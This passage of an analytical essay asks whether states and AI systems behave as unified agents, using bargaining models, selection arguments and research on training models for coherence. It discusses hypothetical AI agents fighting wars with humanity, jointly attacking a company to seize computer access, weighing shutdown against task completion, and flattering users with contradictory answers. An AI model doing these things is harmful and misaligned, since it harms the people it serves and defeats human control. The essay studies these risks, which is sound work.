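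Another participant replied that superintelligences could avoid real wars by simulating them and agreeing in advance to accept the result. For a unified party this is better than fighting, because it offers the same chance of winning without the costs. A divided party might still refuse. In the faction example, a simulated war gives A an even chance of the whole pot. If A divided its winnings as it would after a real war, the faction could expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and would agree, since it expects slightly less, 0.29, from fighting. If A divided them as it would a settlement, the faction could expect only 0.15 and would prefer a real war.

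### Keeping a war limited

Division can also make a war harder to contain once it has begun. Enemies sometimes observe limits without signing anything, as when China and the United States confined their fighting to Korea. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such limits depend on conspicuous stopping places that both sides recognize, such as a coastline. Goldstein fears that humans and AI systems would share few such stopping places, since AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory.

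He gives the following payoffs, with the human side's first:

| | AI side fights total war | AI side fights limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Humans fight limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does best to show restraint if it expects the other to, and to fight without limits otherwise. With these numbers, restraint is worthwhile for the humans only if they think the AI side is more than 50 per cent likely to observe the limits.

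Suppose the AI side consists of 1,000 agents, each of which has a 99.9 per cent chance of observing the limits. If their failures are independent and a single violation leads to total war, the chance that all of them comply is only about 37 per cent. The humans should then fight without limits from the start, although almost every agent they face would have shown restraint. But if the agents are copies that always behave alike, the chance that all of them comply is 99.9 per cent, and restraint is worthwhile with the same payoffs.

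### Joint action without a single decision

AI agents could also act together without all following one decision. Suppose 100 agents are working separately on the same task and can exchange messages. Each could do the task more easily with access to a company's computers. Sixty join an attack on the company, and the other 40 do not.

Although no single decision directs the whole group, the agents that join could still attack together without anything like the taxes, police and polls that Goldstein imagines for an AI government. It may be enough that they all have the same reason to want access. Goldstein also says that AI systems might wage a guerrilla war without being well coordinated.

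If the company tried to negotiate an end to such an attack, an agreement with one agent would help only if the others followed it. This would be a practical problem for any theory of bargaining, even though the attack would not be a war.

Goldstein proposes a democratic state for AI systems as one way to reduce the risk of war. Its government could negotiate for its members and punish those who broke an agreement, which would make its promises more credible and might make peace easier to arrange. The state would probably also make the AI side stronger, so humanity would have to give up more for peace. If better organization raised the AI side's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, the settlements that both sides preferred to war would give it between 0.6 and 0.8 of the pot, instead of between 0.4 and 0.6.

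## Whether competition and training produce unified agents

A divided party may not stay divided. If the AI side in Goldstein's model could not hold its own factions to a bargain, a better organized rival might defeat it, or its members might set up the government he proposes. Defenders of both predictions of conflict can therefore accept that states and AI systems may start out disunited, and argue that competition or training removes the ones that stay that way.

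### What a selection argument needs

This defence borrows its logic from natural selection, and it works only under four conditions:

- Variation: some states or systems are more unified than others.
- Differential survival: the more unified ones last longer, or gain more influence, because they are unified.
- Retention: whatever made them unified persists, or others copy it.
- Enough rounds: the process runs long enough for small advantages to add up.

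Suppose half of a large group of states are unified and half are divided. In each round of conflict, a unified state has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed and a divided one has a 10 per cent chance. Unified states will make up about 63 per cent of the survivors after 10 rounds and 94 per cent after 50. If the chances are 0.1 and 0.2 per cent instead, a divided state is still twice as likely to be destroyed, but unified states will make up only 51 per cent of the survivors after 50 rounds.

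Poor retention can keep the unified share low even when selection is harsh. Suppose the chances are again 5 and 10 per cent, but after each round one state in ten of each type switches to the other, perhaps because a new government loses or regains the support of its army. The unified share will then never rise above about 55 per cent.

### Waltz's comparison with firms

Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, points out that Waltz compared states to firms in a market, and big states to major corporations. Many readers assume instead that he pictured states as Hobbes pictured people without a government.

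Rendall's *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (2022) traces the comparison to a dispute among economists. Critics had observed that several people usually make a firm's decisions and that managers want other things besides profit. In the early 1950s Armen Alchian and Stephen Enke replied that competition would leave mostly profitable firms in business, whatever their managers intended. Enke compared these firms to houseflies found in a warm house on a cold night, which nobody thinks are cleverer than the flies dying outside.

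According to Waltz, competition weakens or eliminates states that act imprudently, and states imitate those that succeed, a process he called socialization. For example, Germany copied French nationalism after it helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe.

Elimination can work even if the surviving states have no idea why they survived, but imitation requires a good deal of unity. Somebody in the state has to notice what worked elsewhere, and everyone else has to carry out the change. If every faction can veto a reform, the state may be unable to copy the institutions that would unite it, so imitation works least well on the most divided states.

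### How rarely states die

Fazal (2004) found in *State Death in the International System* that violent state death, through conquest or occupation, virtually ceased after 1945. According to her 2022 essay *The Return of Conquest?*, a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point.

Competition at that rate is slow by the standards of natural selection. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so the average state had about a 0.5 per cent chance of dying in any year. Suppose the annual chance was 0.35 per cent for unified states and 0.7 per cent for divided ones. Over the 130 years, the unified share would have risen only from 50 to about 61 per cent.

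It is also doubtful that disunity killed these states. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, and that the link between a state's power and its survival was tenuous. Rendall quotes John Setear's similar observation that Germany conquered Belgium and Norway in the Second World War but not Switzerland or Sweden, and that it is hard to believe the last two had conducted their foreign policies so much better. Either disunity or location could explain the death of eighteenth-century Poland, since any single deputy could block its parliament and it lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria, which divided it among themselves.

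*How States Die* (Lemke 2025) casts more doubt on the idea that success in war protects a state. Lemke includes groups that control territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland, and finds that victories in conflict are not associated with longer survival. In a short note on the book, Gleditsch reports that defeat does increase the risk of death, and that the findings fit the idea of a rule-based international society better than they fit realism.

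A realist could answer that states can be punished without being destroyed. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognized. A state that loses a province has a reason to reform its army by imitating more successful states. But a divided state may be unable to do so, and it survives whether or not it reforms.

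In *State Death*, Fazal attributes the decline in violent state deaths largely to a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld. She warns that such deaths could become common again if American power or preferences change.

### How war built centralized states

The best historical case for selection comes from an earlier period. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built centralized states largely because they needed to fight. Armies cost money, so rulers created offices to assess and collect taxes, and borrowed against the revenue. They also took military power away from local lords. Rulers who failed to make these changes tended to lose territory to those who succeeded. Selection also requires that successful changes last, and the offices outlasted the wars.

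Researchers disagree about how far war explains this. In a 2017 study, Scott Abramson gave more weight to trade and economic conditions. *War Did Make States* traced the borders of European states over several centuries and found a close connection between warfare and the territorial growth of the great powers, both before and after the French Revolution. However, it found little support for a drastic "Darwinian" process driven only by conquest and absorption.

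Even if Tilly was right, the wars he described favoured one component of unity, the ability to carry out decisions, much more than the others. A ruler who can tax the whole country and command a single army has that ability, but the country's preferences may still be inconsistent and its aims may still change from one government to the next. France in the 1930s had inherited one of the most centralized administrations in Europe, but its leaders could not agree on how to deal with Hitler.

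### Remaining a great power

Rendall accepts that states survive too easily for survival to explain much. Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive with very different policies. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands dropped out of great-power competition centuries ago and still exist, while some stronger states collapsed. But he argues that it is hard to become a great power and remain one. Since great powers shape international politics more than other states, theorists should ask which traits help a state stay among them.

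Rendall argues that selection at this level favours states that behave as if they wanted influence, even when this makes them less secure. Sweden gave up the competition and enjoyed about three centuries of relative calm. Prussia kept competing and became the core of a German state that dominated the continent but was partitioned after two bids for hegemony. Rendall compares great powers to gamblers at a casino's top table. Only those willing to bet heavily play there, so an observer can predict that the players will take risks without knowing why they came.

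A knockout tournament illustrates the mechanism. Suppose 64 states each start with one unit of power. Half of them avoid all risks. The other 32 fight in pairs at even odds, and each winner takes the loser's power and fights another winner. After five rounds, one state has 32 units, 31 have none, and the cautious states still have one each. The only great power is a gambler, even though gambling gave no advantage on average.

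This version of the argument needs much less unity than Mearsheimer's derivation does. The winning state must be able to fight and must keep taking risks from one round to the next, but it does not need consistent preferences or a long-term plan. Rendall thinks institutions and inherited beliefs about a country's role in the world can supply the necessary continuity, without anyone deliberately pursuing influence. Snyder's logrolling coalitions might even do well for a while, since they expand more readily than a unified government would.

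However, they might not do well for long. In Rendall's account, extreme nationalism raised German and Japanese influence in the 1930s by helping both countries mobilize, but later led to their defeat. The trait that selection favours therefore depends on the period considered. There have also been few great powers at any time, so chance has played a large part in which of them lasted.

### Grace's argument about coherence

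The defence of the coherent AI agent assumption starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Shah had objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so coherence alone predicts nothing. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that the objection concerns what is logically possible, while forecasters want to know what is likely. Coherence could make some kinds of behaviour more common even if it rules none out.

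She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. Her example is two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happily chatting. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars behave the same way for now, but the second couple has a reason to settle their disagreement and will probably drive off when they do.

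Grace applies the same idea to an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership without mornings, $1 more than it first agreed to pay. Some utility function would rank this sequence highest. But if the program really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it makes these choices.

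Agents may become more coherent because they reform themselves, because their makers reform them, or because coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones. Grace expects the result to resemble the original agent with fewer internal conflicts. An agent that trades anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting some elaborate sequence of trades. It will then waste less and so pursue its existing goals more effectively.

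Grace has considerable doubts about how far the pressure toward coherence goes. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still contradict themselves in the Allais paradox. An agent with no preferences, only tendencies to act in certain ways, may not face this pressure at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace was the main author, adds that an agent will correct an inconsistency only if it can detect it, stands to lose enough to make correction a priority, is motivated by that loss, and can change its own preferences. It concludes that the pressure exists but may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

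### Who would run the money pumps

The pressure on an agent to become consistent depends partly on who would exploit its inconsistency. A trader would have to discover that the agent's preferences are circular, control the goods involved, and persuade it to keep trading. The agent's owner would also have to keep paying. A company whose purchasing program bought back the same item three times in a morning would probably switch the program off or correct that one mistake.

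Correcting one inconsistent preference leaves an agent's others in place. An agent that chooses among 100 goods could have circular preferences in any of 161,700 sets of three. Traders would find only the circles they could profit from. They could expose inconsistent prices for computing time, which is for sale, but they would have little chance to expose inconsistent preferences between finishing a task and being switched off, because nobody offers an agent a series of trades between those outcomes. The argument for power-seeking depends on preferences of this second kind, which exploitation would do very little to correct.

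An agent with inconsistent preferences is more likely to waste resources on its own, as with the taxi rides between three cities, than to lose them to a trader who exploits it. This waste can matter a great deal to a company that pays for the agent's time, so the most likely source of pressure on the agent to become coherent is the company's choice of how to train it.

### Reward, long tasks and deliberate training

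Developers put pressure on a model in at least three ways, and each could have a different effect on its unity.

Ordinary training raises a model's score on its tasks, so it discourages inconsistency only where inconsistency lowers that score. Suppose developers reward a model whenever a user likes its answer. One user believes that a new missile will prevent war, another believes that it will cause one, and the model agrees with both. It earns both rewards, but would have lost one by giving both users the same answer, so this training would strengthen the contradiction.

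Developers also want agents that can finish long tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure.

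To complete such tasks, a model must pursue an aim through many steps and choose its actions partly for their expected effects. But the person who sets the task supplies the aim, and the measurement does not show that the model would keep pursuing it afterwards. Sixteen hours is also short compared with the decades a state needs to bid for hegemony. If a model failed at a constant rate and had an even chance of finishing a 16-hour task, it would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finishing a 160-hour task.

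In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) expect long tasks to reward models that respond to setbacks in a stable way, since after each failure a model must decide whether to persist, change its approach or ask for help. They acknowledge that current models' personas still drift during long conversations and work sessions.

Developers can also train models directly for consistency. Jhaveri and colleagues mention methods that teach a model to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue, and note that such training can reinforce harmful traits as well as good ones.

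### Training models to maximize expected utility

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested the most direct form of this training. They gave six small language models written cases from 20 fields, including medicine, finance and education, and asked how likely an event was. In a separate session, they presented the same case, stated how bad each possible error would be, and asked for a decision.

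In one case, a student has passed none of his courses, and the model must decide whether to offer him support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If p is the probability that he drops out, support has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100 and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × 1,000. The two are equal when

p = 100 ÷ (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

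A model that puts the probability at 30 per cent should therefore offer support. If the two costs were reversed, the threshold would be about 91 per cent, and the same model should do nothing.

Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. The stated probabilities also shifted when the costs appeared, although the costs did not affect whether the student would drop out. Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on examples that paired its own earlier probability with the action that minimized expected cost.

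The decision rule transferred well to new fields. For models trained to answer without reasoning, the error rate was at most three percentage points higher in unfamiliar fields than in familiar ones. The rule transferred less well to new descriptions of the same choice. When the researchers left a class of descriptions out of training, such as bets and trades, the models acted against their stated probabilities in 16 to 43 per cent of cases described that way. They did so less often than before training, but still too often to show a general grasp of expected utility.

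Models trained to reason step by step did better on familiar descriptions, where the three strongest erred less than 2 per cent of the time. But on unfamiliar classes of description, three of the six did worse than they had when told to reason before training.

The experiment shows that developers can train a model to apply a decision rule much more consistently, at least when the model is small and chooses between two actions. It provides little evidence about what aims such a model would have, because every prompt supplied the costs. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would serve opposite aims if the prompts called for them. Training would have made it more consistent and given it some ability to plan, but no stable aims of its own.

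### How training differs from competition among states

| Condition | States | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Different institutions and beliefs, but few great powers | Many possible settings of the weights |
| What counts as success | Keeping territory and influence | A high score in training |
| Retention | Institutions and beliefs, which new governments may change | Weights, until someone retrains the model |
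| Rounds | A few major wars in a century | Often many thousands of training steps |

Training shapes a network much more strongly than competition shapes states, although training is not a contest between rivals. The algorithm calculates how each weight affected the score and adjusts that weight, so a network can improve without any other network failing. If unity raised the score, training would have far more opportunity to produce it than war has had to produce unified states.

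But training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, and towards coherence only as far as coherence helps earn it. This may be why researchers have not consistently found larger models to be more coherent. Training also has little effect on choices that rarely come up. If no training task requires a model to weigh its own survival against a user's instructions, its preferences on that question will be a by-product of what it learned elsewhere, and may not be consistent.

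### Selection on the parts

Competition also takes place inside states, and it can favour people whose success harms the state. Rendall draws on biologists who study selection at several levels at once. A firm gains if its employees work long hours for low pay and never leave for a rival, but each employee may do better by looking after himself. Similarly, nationalism would have strengthened the armies of nineteenth-century monarchs, but it threatened their dynasties, so for a long time they kept nationalists out of power.

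Armed forces offer a more recent example. States often seize very small pieces of territory, and *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) traces many of these attempts to officers' concern for their own careers. Suppose a tenth of a country's officers are such careerists, and each round of promotions doubles their number relative to the others. After four rounds they will make up 64 per cent of the officer corps, perhaps before the country has fought a war that could reveal the damage. Rendall's sources on firms suggest that the interests of the parts and the whole align more closely when competition between groups is frequent and severe, but for most states the threat of destruction has been neither frequent nor severe since 1945.

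Officials in a state may compete for promotions, but training adjusts all of a neural network's circuits to improve a single score. If a conflict between two circuits lowers that score, training will therefore tend to correct it. Training does not push two circuits to agree if they are never active in the same situation or if their disagreement does not lower the score. The delivery robot that learned both "go north" and "head for the red door" could keep both rules indefinitely, as long as the charger stayed where it was.

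Developers may also keep a system's parts separate because it works better that way. In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues withheld some of the costs, so that a model had to recognize when it could not justify any decision. Models that learned to recognize these cases and decide the others at the same time became worse at deciding. For five of the six models, the researchers got the best results by training one copy to check whether any costs were missing and a second copy to decide the complete cases. The two copies divided the work and did not conflict with each other.
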